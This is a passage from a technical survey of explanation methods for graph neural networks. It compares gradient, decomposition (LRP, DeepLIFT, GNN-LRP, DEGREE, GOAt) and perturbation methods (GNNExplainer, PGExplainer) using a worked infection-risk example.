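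| Baseline value of each neighbour | $t$: score of $a$ and of $b$ | $t$: score of $c$ | Three healthy neighbours: score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

With a baseline of 0, the method explains the infected neighbourhood but not the healthy one. With a baseline of 1, it explains only the healthy one. A baseline of 0.1, which might be the share of the population that is infected, gives scores in both cases, and $c$ gets a small negative score for being healthy. But no neighbour is ever one-tenth infected. One solution, called expected gradients, is to sample many baselines from the data and average the results. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this method as reducing the dependence on any one baseline, and cites work arguing that different baselines represent different ideas of what it means for a feature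 to be missing.

An all-zero baseline is common for graphs but not always neutral. If a node has one feature per chemical element, set to 1 for its own element and 0 for the others, all zeros describe an atom of no element. Baldassarre and Azizpour coded binary features, such as healthy or sick, as −1 and 1, so a baseline of 0 would be halfway between the two. Zeroing the node features also leaves the edges in place, so the baseline for a molecule has the same bonds but every atom's features are zero.

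A basic check on a baseline is what the model predicts for it. *WOMBAT* (2026) uses zeros for both node and edge features to explain 14 networks that detect patterns in molecules, and justifies the choice by noting that all 14 predict no pattern for that input. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. The photograph would pass the check, but its contents would then affect the explanation. They therefore want the baseline to carry no signal.

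Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, call the interpolation from zero ill-posed because a graph has no straight lines. This seems too strong, since the feature matrix is an ordinary array of numbers, and a line between two arrays is well defined even if the points on it describe no real graph. Their method instead uses as its baseline another node of the same graph, as far as possible from the one being explained, and follows the shortest paths between the two. It multiplies the change in features at each step along these paths by the derivative and sums the results.

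Experiments by Simpson and colleagues give a reason to distrust the zero baseline. On four synthetic datasets and three citation networks, they blanked out the nodes that ordinary integrated gradients ranked highest with a zero baseline, and the model's confidence rose on average instead of falling. Their own method has drawbacks, however. A path of three edges gives only three terms, a very coarse approximation to an integral. The method also explains why the model treats a node differently from a distant one, rather than why it gave the node its label.

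### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping starts from the last layer of the network instead of the input. It requires a particular architecture, in which a readout averages the final node vectors and a single linear layer turns the average into class scores. Pope and colleagues write $F^L_{k,n}$ for the $k$-th entry of node $n$'s vector after the last layer $L$. With $N$ nodes, the average $e_k$ and the score of class $c$ are

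$$e_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N F^L_{k,n}, \qquad y^c = \sum_k w^c_k e_k$$

where $w^c_k$ is a trained weight. CAM applies the same weights to each node separately:

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}}[n] = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w^c_k F^L_{k,n}\right)$$

The result is one score per node, with no scores for edges or input features. CAM doesn't need a backward pass, and He and colleagues list it as a decomposition method.

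Grad-CAM removes the restriction on the architecture by replacing the trained weights with average derivatives, which it can compute for any layer $l$:

$$\alpha^{l,c}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^l_{k,n}}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}[l,n] = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^{l,c}_k F^l_{k,n}\right)$$

If the network has the architecture that CAM requires, the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to $F^L_{k,n}$ is $w^c_k/N$ for every node, so Grad-CAM at the last layer gives the same heat map as CAM, apart from the constant factor $1/N$.

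Yuan and colleagues object that both methods assume the final node vectors reflect the importance of the input nodes, which may not be true. After three layers of message passing, an atom's vector also contains information from atoms up to three bonds away, so a high score may be due to one of those atoms. Grad-CAM can use an earlier layer, where the vectors are less mixed, but it averages each feature's derivative over all the nodes. If a feature raises the class score at half the nodes and lowers it equally at the other half, the average is 0 and the feature disappears from the explanation.

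Pope and colleagues also used the heat maps to look for recurring patterns, counting how often each connected group of highlighted atoms occurred across all the molecules in a dataset. The most frequent groups included amides, sulfonamides and aromatic structures, which chemists recognise as functional groups, although Pope and colleagues leave it to experiments to confirm their role. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier paper by the same team, had also tried to locate such groups.

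According to Yuan and colleagues, neither method can explain node classification, because a node's prediction doesn't come from a readout over all the nodes. CAM therefore does not apply to $t$. One could still apply the Grad-CAM formula to the input layer of the infection example, but the average derivative there is 0, so every score is 0.

### Gradients on edges

For edges without features, Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest collecting the scores from the intermediate steps of message passing, where each edge carries a vector. A more direct method is to treat the entries of the adjacency matrix as inputs. He and colleagues give each edge a weight $\omega_{ij}$, equal to 1 in the original graph, and score it by

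$$\text{GRAD}_v(i,j) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\Phi(v; G)$$

where $\Phi(v; G)$ is the model's output for node $v$ in graph $G$. This is the effect of weakening the edge very slightly, whereas a user would normally want to know the effect of removing it.

In a network with a single linear layer, the derivative for an edge equals the effect of removing it. With more linear layers, the two can differ because a message may cross the same edge twice. Suppose a message goes from $v$ to a neighbour and back over an undirected edge of weight $\omega$, and contributes $\omega^2$ to the output. At $\omega = 1$ the derivative is 2, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 1. He et al. prove that the two measures agree again for linear networks if the edge has a separate weight in each layer. With ReLUs, they can still differ, because the derivative through an inactive neuron is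 0 regardless of what the edge would do if the neuron were active.

With edge weights, the infection example becomes $s = \omega_a x_a + \omega_b x_b + \omega_c x_c$. The derivative for each edge is 0, again because of saturation. Integrated gradients from a baseline with no edges assigns a half to each of the edges from $a$ and $b$, as it did for the nodes. It computes this using graphs with edge weights such as 0.1 or 0.4, so it has the problem of introduced evidence.

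The same difficulty affects node features that can only be 0 or 1. A second model with output $\max(x_a, x_b, x_c)$ agrees with the original on every possible neighbourhood. But backpropagation through a maximum typically passes the gradient to only one of the tied inputs, so the derivative for $t$ is 1 for either $a$ or $b$ and 0 for the other two. Baldassarre and Azizpour saw this in trained networks, where their methods found only one of two sick neighbours with maximum aggregation but both with sum aggregation. The two models here differ only at values between 0 and 1. No person has such values, but the derivatives depend on them. At $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$, for example, the original gives 0.8 and the maximum gives 0.4.

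## Decomposition methods

A decomposition method divides the output score among the parts of the input, so each importance score is a share of the prediction. Most of these methods work backwards from the output. They split the score among the neurons of the layer below, then split each share again, and continue down to the input. Gradient methods also make a backward pass, but they pass back rates of change.

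Ideally the total stays the same at every layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for image classifiers. They write the requirement as

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

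where $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, meaning its share of the score. This property is conservation. It resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, but LRP divides the output itself, not its difference from the output at a baseline.

Conservation alone does not determine the size of each share. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can meet, and they warn that some of these rules are misleading. Suppose a neuron adds inputs of 3, 1 and −2 to get 2. We could divide the 2 in proportion to the absolute size of each input, giving 1, 1/3 and 2/3. These shares add up to 2, but the third input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

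### The rules of LRP

Let $z_{ik} = a_i w_{ik}$ be what neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $k$ in the next layer, which is its activation times the weight of the connection. The basic rule divides the relevance of $k$ in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_h z_{hk}} R_k$$

A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it gets back from each of them. This rule fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.99, a relevance of 1 becomes 300 for one neuron and −299 for the other. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

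$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_h z_{hk} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\sum_h z_{hk}\right)} R_k$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the two shares are 2.97 and −2.96, which add up to only 0.01, so the added term has absorbed almost all the relevance. The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones. The table applies the three rules to a neuron with a relevance of 2.

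| Contribution to the neuron | Basic rule | Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Z-plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |

According to Yuan and colleagues, Baldassarre and Azizpour used the epsilon rule on graph networks, while Schwarzenberg and colleagues used the z-plus rule. Different layers of a network can also use different rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the classification layer and another rule in the convolutional layers.

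Decomposition methods for graph networks also need a rule for handling the edges. The message from node $i$ to node $k$ contributes a product of three numbers: the entry $A_{ik}$ of the adjacency matrix, a feature of $i$ and a trained weight. If both the edge and the feature count as inputs, the product could be credited to either. Yuan and colleagues explain that LRP avoids this ambiguity by treating the adjacency matrix as part of the model. For any one graph, the matrix entries are fixed numbers, so $A_{ik}$ times the trained weight acts as a single weight, and the layer is an ordinary linear layer. If the matrix also received a share of the output, the node scores would no longer add up to the output. The drawback is that LRP scores nodes and their features but not the structure that connects them.

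Excitation Backprop, which Pope and colleagues adapted to graphs, reads the same backward step as a statement about probability. It assigns a probability of 1 to the output neuron and computes the others by the law of total probability:

$$P(i) = \sum_k P(i \mid k)\, P(k), \qquad P(i \mid k) = \frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the neuron in the table, the conditional probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. When activations are non-negative, these equal the proportions in the z-plus rule, so the method, like that rule, leaves out evidence against a prediction.

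### Constant terms and DeepLIFT

In the infection example, $y = 1 - h$ with $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$, and $h = 0$ for $t$. The output neuron receives 1 from the constant term and $-1 \times 0 = 0$ from $h$. The epsilon rule therefore gives

$$R_{\text{constant}} = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon} \approx 1, \qquad R_h = \frac{0}{1 + \varepsilon} = 0$$

There is nothing left to pass down from $h$:

$$R_a = R_b = \frac{-1}{-1 - \varepsilon} \times 0 = 0, \qquad R_c = 0$$

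The neighbours' scores add up to 0 although the output is 1, so conservation fails over the nodes and holds only if we count the constant as a recipient. This is not specific to $t$. Whenever at least one neighbour is infected, $h$ is 0 and the constant receives the whole score. When none is infected, the output is 0 and there is no score to divide. LRP with the epsilon rule would therefore give every neighbour 0 in every case.

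One remedy is to distribute the constants among the inputs. In an example with a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues add an equal share of the constant to each input's contribution. If we do this at both steps, the output's constant goes to $h$, giving it a relevance of 1. The constant inside the ReLU is also 1, so each neighbour's contribution rises by 1/3, from −1, −1 and 0 to −2/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Dividing the relevance in these proportions gives $a$ and $b$ 2/3 each and $c$ −1/3. The scores now add up to 1, and the healthy neighbour counts against the high risk, but the scores depend on the choice to share the constants equally.

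LRP with the z-plus rule still lacks implementation invariance, as does guided backpropagation. The rule passes nothing to $h$ because $h$ has a negative weight. But in the equivalent form $y = s - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$, it passes the whole score to the first $s$ and then half each to $a$ and $b$.

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem with constants by explaining a difference. The user chooses a reference input, which plays the part of a baseline, and the method computes every neuron's activation for it. The contributions $C$ of the inputs must then add up to the change in the output $t$ from its reference value:

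$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

A constant is the same for both inputs, so its difference is 0 and it receives no score. DeepLIFT uses multipliers instead of derivatives. A multiplier is an input's contribution divided by the change in that input. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear step with one input, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input. Multipliers along a path are multiplied together, as derivatives are, so one backward pass is enough.

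With three healthy neighbours as the reference, $1 - s$ starts at 1, $h$ at 1 and $y$ at 0. For $t$ they are −1, 0 and 1. The multiplier for the ReLU is therefore

$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta(1 - s)} = \frac{0 - 1}{-1 - 1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The multipliers from a neighbour to $1 - s$ and from $h$ to $y$ are both −1. Multiplying them by the multiplier from $1 - s$ to $h$, which is $\frac{1}{2}$, gives $(-1) \times \frac{1}{2} \times (-1) = \frac{1}{2}$. The features of $a$ and $b$ differ from the reference by 1 and that of $c$ by 0, so the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. These equal the integrated gradients from the same baseline, but DeepLIFT computes them without summing over points along a path.

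The scores still depend on the reference, as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the usual frequencies of the four bases as the reference, or averaged the scores over references made by shuffling the sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the reference and the rule for nonlinear steps as the method's only crucial settings.

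That second choice can matter just as much. Suppose a model computes a risk score as the smaller of two neighbours' viral loads, $x_a - \text{ReLU}(x_a - x_b)$, where $x_a = 2$ and $x_b = 1$. With zeros as the reference, the Rescale rule gives the entire score of 1 to $b$, although the score would be 0 without $a$. DeepLIFT's alternative, the RevealCancel rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately, averages over the order in which they are added, and gives each neighbour 1/2.

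### Scores for walks

The methods described so far score nodes. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues argue in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) that a node's score does not show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections. Their method, GNN-LRP, treats the connection matrix $\Lambda$ as the input to be explained. This matrix is usually the adjacency matrix with an added connection from each node to itself.

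This matrix enters the computation once in every layer, so its entries multiply one another. In a linear network with two layers, for example, information from node $u$ that reaches $w$ through $v$ contributes $\lambda_{uv}\lambda_{vw}x_u$ times the trained weights. That product belongs to the walk $(u, v, w)$. The same idea extends to a network with $T$ layers and ReLUs, provided it has no constant terms. Doubling every entry of $\Lambda$ then multiplies the output by $2^T$, and Schnake and colleagues prove that a Taylor expansion around a point approaching zero leaves only terms with exactly $T$ edges:

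$$f(\Lambda) = \sum_B R_B, \qquad R_B = \frac{1}{\alpha_B!}\, \frac{\partial^T f}{\partial \lambda_{E_1} \cdots \partial \lambda_{E_T}}\, \lambda_{E_1} \cdots \lambda_{E_T}$$

Each $B$ is a collection of $T$ edges, and $\alpha_B!$ corrects for edges that occur in it more than once. A walk also records the order of the edges, so it shows whether a message crossed an edge in the first layer or the last. The scores of all walks that use the same collection of edges add up to $R_B$.

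Computing derivatives of order $T$ is impractical, so GNN-LRP goes backwards through the layers and at each one keeps only the relevance that arrives at the next node of the chosen walk. For a GCN, the share that goes from neuron $k$ of node $K$ to neuron $j$ of node $J$ is

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \hat{w}_{jk}}{\sum_J \sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \hat{w}_{jk}}\, R_{kL\dots}, \qquad \hat{w} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

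where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. If $\gamma$ is 0, this is the basic rule of LRP, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z-plus rule.

A walk is a route through the layered computation graph, so the number of walks grows quickly with depth. Consider $t$ and its three neighbours, with messages crossing each edge in both directions and each node also sending a message to itself. Explaining a deeper network's prediction for $t$ on these four nodes would require scoring the following numbers of walks.

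| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks ending at $t$ | 4 | 10 | 28 | 76 | 208 | 568 |

In its simplest form, GNN-LRP makes a separate backward pass for each walk, which later methods avoid. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026, originally 2022) scores a subgraph by adding up the scores of all the walks inside it. It sums over nodes one layer at a time, so computation grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026, originally 2023) searches for the highest-scoring walks by taking maxima instead of sums. The search is exact for walks between individual neurons but approximate for walks between nodes.

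He and colleagues proposed what they describe as an exact search for the top walk between nodes. In their infection task, where the network predicts the distance to the nearest infected node, the exact search recovered the correct path in 99.07 per cent of cases. The approximate search, which averages over each node's neurons, recovered it in 91.12 per cent of cases and took about the same time.

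Walks can reveal information that node scores miss. Schnake and colleagues trained a graph network to classify the sentiment of sentences and compared it with a model that adds up a score for each word. The simpler model counted "like" as positive even after "didn't", whereas the graph network's walks through neighbouring words showed that it accounted for the negation. The walks also showed that the network wrongly treated the name Hugh Grant as positive evidence and Sandra Bullock as negative.

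### DEGREE and GOAt

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *DEGREE*, decompose the network in the forward direction. The user picks a group of nodes, and the method splits every vector in the network into a target portion that comes from the group and a background portion that comes from everything else. A linear layer can process the two separately. They share its constant term in proportion to their absolute sizes. At a ReLU, the target portion goes first:

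$$X^{\text{target}} \to \text{ReLU}(X^{\text{target}}), \qquad X^{\text{background}} \to \text{ReLU}(X^{\text{target}} + X^{\text{background}}) - \text{ReLU}(X^{\text{target}})$$

The group's score is the target portion at the output. Because the method scores whole groups, it can find joint effects that separate node scores would miss. To choose a subgraph, it starts from single nodes and enlarges the groups step by step, comparing candidates by how much they add to the scores of randomly sampled groups of nearby nodes.

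The order in which the groups are processed at the ReLU can change the result. Suppose one group contributes 2 and the rest contribute −3, so the ReLU's output is 0. If the first group is the target, its portion after the ReLU is 2 and the background's is −2, but if the rest are the target, both portions are 0. In the infection example, both portions of $h$ are 0 for $t$, so the formula for sharing the output's constant becomes 0/0. For the rewritten model $y = s - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$, the method scores $a$ and $b$ at 1/2 each and the two together at 1.

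GOAt, short for Graph Output Attribution, writes the output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) give the example of the term $10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$. The term is 0 if any of its three edges is missing, so each edge receives an equal share of 10/3. $A_{11}$ also occurs in the term $8A_{11}A_{13}A_{33}$, which gives it another 8/3, for a total of 6. These products correspond to GNN-LRP's walks at the level of single neurons, as He and colleagues show, so the faster algorithms for walks can compute them too.

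To include nonlinear functions, GOAt adds a factor for each neuron, equal to the neuron's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. The factor depends on the graph, so the method divides the factor's share equally among the features and edges that could have influenced it. It then subtracts the network's output for an all-zero input, so the scores add up to the change in output.

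For $t$, the ReLU is inactive, so every product that contains an edge is 0. Only the correction for the all-zero input remains, and its size is 1. The method counts all three edges within reach of the neuron as having influenced it, so it divides the correction equally and gives each edge 1/3. The total is right, but the edge from the healthy neighbour $c$ gets as much credit as the other two.

*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) extends LRP to networks for graphs that change over time. The method arranges the part of the graph that a prediction depends on as a tree and divides the prediction's score along the branches, keeping the total unchanged.

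### Whether using the model's weights makes a method trustworthy

Yuan and colleagues consider LRP's results more trustworthy because the method works directly from the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues say that DEGREE guarantees faithful explanations because it neither alters the input nor trains a second model. Scores computed this way cannot be artefacts of a chemically impossible molecule or of a second network that imitates the first badly, and they are the same on every run.

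However, the weights do not determine how to divide the output. For $t$, with the same weights, the score of $a$ is 0 under the epsilon rule, 2/3 under equal sharing of the constants, and 1/2 under DeepLIFT. Guided backpropagation also uses the weights. The claim is therefore too strong if it means that access to the parameters makes a score correct.

Explanations of trained networks also depend on the rule. Schnake and colleagues tested explanations by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order set by the explanation's scores and averaging the model's output along the way, so a higher figure is better. On a GCN trained on synthetic graphs, changing only the rule raised GNN-LRP's score from 1.86 with $\gamma = 0$ to 2.72 with their preferred settings, compared with 0.75 for a random order. On another type of network, the corresponding figures were 0.87, 2.29 and 0.04. GNN-LRP did best in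 most of their tests, but on the sentiment model GNNExplainer, which trains a mask instead of using decomposition, scored slightly higher (20.23 against 20.05).

The right rule also depends on the architecture. Schnake and colleagues give separate rules for three types of graph network. One model they explained predicts a molecule's dipole moment, and its last step computes the length of a vector. GNN-LRP cannot handle that step, so they explained the vector's component in its predicted direction instead. DEGREE needs its own rule for the softmax function in attention networks. It divides each attention weight in proportion to the exponentials of the two portions' absolute sizes. Because $e^0 = 1$, a portion of 0 receives about 27 per cent of the weight when the background portion is 1, even though it contributed nothing.

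Deriving such rules takes expertise, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, and often extra programming. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a study of biological networks, used existing software for sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients and GNNExplainer, but needed a custom implementation of LRP for its own model. This implementation specified how to divide relevance between a node's own vector and its neighbours' messages, and how to pass it back through the readout. Checking that the scores add up to the output can catch some mistakes in such code, but not a rule that credits the wrong neurons while preserving the total.

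## Perturbation methods

A perturbation method changes the input, runs the target model on it and compares the new output with the old one. Unlike a derivative at one point, it can measure the effect of a large change, such as removing a whole edge. But there are far too many ways to change a graph to try them all.

The survey by Yuan and colleagues places six methods in this family and describes their shared loop. The explainer generates a mask, applies it to the input graph, and runs the target model on what remains. If the prediction stays close to the original, the mask has kept the important parts. The explainer uses the result to generate the next mask, and repeats the loop until the mask keeps little of the graph but still preserves the prediction. The methods differ in how they generate masks, whether the masks cover nodes, edges or features, and how they compare predictions.

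The simplest perturbation is to remove one part at a time. In the infection example, removing $a$ leaves $b$, so $s = 1$ and $y$ stays at 1. Removing $b$ alone or $c$ alone doesn't change $y$ either, so all three neighbours score 0, even though removing $a$ and $b$ together changes $y$ to 0. Keeping one neighbour at a time gives a different result, since $y$ is 1 with $a$ or $b$ alone and 0 with $c$ alone. Most perturbation methods take this second approach and look for a small part of the graph that is enough for the prediction. Methods that look for the smallest change that alters the prediction give counterfactual explanations, which are a separate kind.

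### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer scores a subgraph $G_S$ with features $X_S$ by its mutual information with the prediction $Y$, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$\max_{G_S} \text{MI}(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one class has probability 1. A limit on the size of $G_S$ keeps the explanation short. Since the target model is already trained, $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to minimise the second term:

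$$H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\Phi(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)\right]$$

where $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the target model gives. Ying and colleagues say that the best subgraph in effect maximises the probability of the original prediction. That does not follow, because the model can also be certain of a different class. If we read $y$ as the probability that $t$ falls ill, the empty subgraph gives $y = 0$ with no uncertainty at all, which makes it a perfect explanation of a high risk score.

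The version that they recommend for explaining a predicted label $\hat{y}$, and optimise by gradient descent, does not have this problem. It replaces the entropy with the cross-entropy for that label:

$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X = X_c)$$

$A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and the features of the computation graph. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns each entry of the trainable matrix $M$ into a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights form a soft edge mask. The operator $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

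The soft mask comes from a relaxation of the original search over subgraphs. Suppose we draw a random subgraph by including each edge independently with its own probability. We would like to minimise the expected loss over such subgraphs, but GNNExplainer computes the loss only once, for an average graph whose edge weights are the probabilities. Ying and colleagues call this an upper bound on the expected loss, assuming that the loss is convex, but acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for neural networks. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound, so a low loss on the average graph does not guarantee good subgraphs. In the infection example, suppose the edges from $a$ and $b$ each have probability 1/2. The average graph has $s = 1$ and $y = 1$, but a quarter of the random subgraphs contain neither edge and have $y = 0$. Ying and colleagues justify the procedure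 empirically, reporting that it often finds high-quality explanations when they add penalties.

One penalty is the sum of the mask's weights, multiplied by 0.005, which favours small explanations. Another is the entropy of each weight $m$,

$$-m \log m - (1 - m)\log(1 - m)$$

which is 0 when $m$ is 0 or 1 and largest at 1/2, so it pushes the mask towards a hard one. GNNExplainer can train a feature mask $F$ at the same time. The features then become $Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$, where $Z$ is the random draw from the data that stands in for masked features. After 100 to 300 training steps, it discards the edges with low weights and returns the connected piece that contains the node.

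### Masks that tie

For $t$, the edge mask has three weights, and $s = m_a + m_b$ because $c$ contributes nothing. With a size penalty of strength $\lambda$, the loss is

$$-\log \min(1,\ m_a + m_b) + \lambda(m_a + m_b + m_c)$$

The weight $m_c$ only adds to the penalty, so it should be 0. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, raising $m_a + m_b$ lowers the loss until the sum reaches 1, after which it only adds to the penalty. Every mask with $m_a + m_b = 1$ and $m_c = 0$ is therefore optimal, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8).

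The starting values determine which of these we get. If gradient descent adjusts the weights directly, $m_a$ and $m_b$ always change by the same amount, so starting at (0.3, 0.1) leads to (0.6, 0.4), and starting at (0.1, 0.3) leads to (0.4, 0.6). A reader would conclude that $a$ mattered more in the first case and $b$ in the second. The entropy penalty makes this worse because it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and positive everywhere between them, so these two masks become the only optimal ones. The explanation then includes only one of the two infected neighbours, and the random starting values determine which.

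The same happens with trained networks. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, ran GNNExplainer three times on the same model with different random seeds and compared the ten highest-scoring edges from each run. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that occur in either. The index was between 0.18 and 0.19 on IMDB-B, a dataset of social networks, so two runs typically shared about three of their ten edges. On proteins it was 0.28. It was 0.80 on the AIDS dataset of molecules, but those molecules average only about 16 edges, so any two choices of ten would overlap a good deal. The quality of the explanations hardly varied between runs. Kosan and colleagues infer that many explanations of similar quality exist and that no single one is complete.

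### The original GNNExplainer experiments

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic datasets in which a motif determines each node's label. In BA-Shapes, they attached 80 five-node, house-shaped motifs to a random graph of 300 nodes and added some random edges. The model had to predict whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. BA-Community consists of two such graphs joined together, with node features added. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached, and Tree-Grid has 80 three-by-three grids in place of the rings.

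The experiment tested how well each method's scores separated the motif's edges, taken as the correct answer, from the other edges. The metric was the AUC, the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random edge outside the motif, so guessing gives 0.5. The baselines were gradients on the adjacency matrix and the attention weights of a separately trained attention network. The table gives the scores that Luo and colleagues later listed.

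| | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| Attention weights | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.612 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

Ying and colleagues reported an average improvement of 17.1 per cent and a maximum of 43.0 per cent. The maximum is the relative gain over attention weights on Tree-Grid (0.875 against 0.612). The gain over gradients is 31 per cent on Tree-Grid, but only about 5 per cent on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. For the subgraphs they displayed, Ying and colleagues set the size limit to the size of the motif, which a user with a real dataset would not know.

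### Introduced evidence

A soft mask can preserve a prediction by using fractional edge weights, which no subgraph of the original graph has. Suppose a person has four infected neighbours and the mask gives each edge a weight of 0.25. The weights add up to 1, so $y = 1$ and the mask seems to have worked. But this prediction depends on the four fractions together, and if we then discard every edge with a weight below 0.5, no edges are left and $y$ is 0.

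The entropy penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the weights are still free to settle between 0 and 1. Hard masks avoid it but rule out ordinary gradient descent, so some methods search without gradients. Others sample weights that are nearly hard. PGExplainer does this with the binary concrete distribution. For each edge, it draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes the weight

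$$\hat{e} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1 - \epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\omega$ is trainable and the temperature $\tau$ is a setting. The randomness is all in $\epsilon$, so the weight changes smoothly with $\omega$, and training can adjust it. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the weight becomes 1 with probability $\sigma(\omega)$ and 0 otherwise.

With $\omega = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.7$, the weight is 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and 0.9998 at a temperature of 0.1. Over all values of $\epsilon$, 80 per cent of the weights lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at the higher temperature but only 11 per cent at the lower one. A low temperature therefore pushes most weights close to 0 or 1, but Luo and colleagues warn that it can hinder training, and found that relatively high temperatures worked well. Higher temperatures leave more fractional weights, so how much sampling reduces introduced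 evidence depends on the temperature.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every prediction, whereas PGExplainer reuses its shared network. In the design that Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) presented in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, the network explains the prediction for node $v$ by computing a value for the edge between $i$ and $j$ from the target model's final vectors $z$ for all three nodes:

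$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network. The semicolons mean that the vectors are joined end to end. For graph classification, $z_v$ is omitted. During training, PGExplainer samples masks from these values, runs the target model on the masked graphs, and adjusts the shared network so that the new predictions match the original ones over the whole training set.

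Sharing changes which explanation wins a tie. Suppose the final vectors record who is infected and $a$ and $b$ are otherwise alike. The network then has to include both edges with the same probability $\theta$. If we use $1 - y$ as the loss and a low temperature, the prediction fails only when both edges are missing, and the expected loss with the size penalty is

$$(1 - \theta)^2 + 2\lambda\theta$$

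This is smallest at $\theta = 1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the strength of Luo and colleagues' size penalty, each edge has a probability of 0.95, so the explanation keeps both infected neighbours. Without sharing, keeping only one would give a lower total, 0.05 instead of 0.0975. Sharing therefore prevents the method from dropping redundant evidence, which sampling alone would not do.

In the infection example, the target model computes a node's final vector from its neighbours alone, so the vector for $a$ does not contain whether $a$ is infected. PGExplainer's shared network can therefore distinguish an infected neighbour from a healthy one only if their own neighbourhoods differ. GNNExplainer does not have this problem. Most trained networks include a node's own vector at each layer, which makes the problem less serious, but PGExplainer is still limited to what the final vectors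 contain.

Luo and colleagues also propose two optional penalties. The first, a budget, penalizes only total weight above a chosen limit. The second encourages similar weights on edges that share a node, so that the explanation is connected. The second would be a mistake for $t$, because all three edges meet at $t$ and the penalty would pull the weight of the healthy neighbour's edge towards those of the other two.

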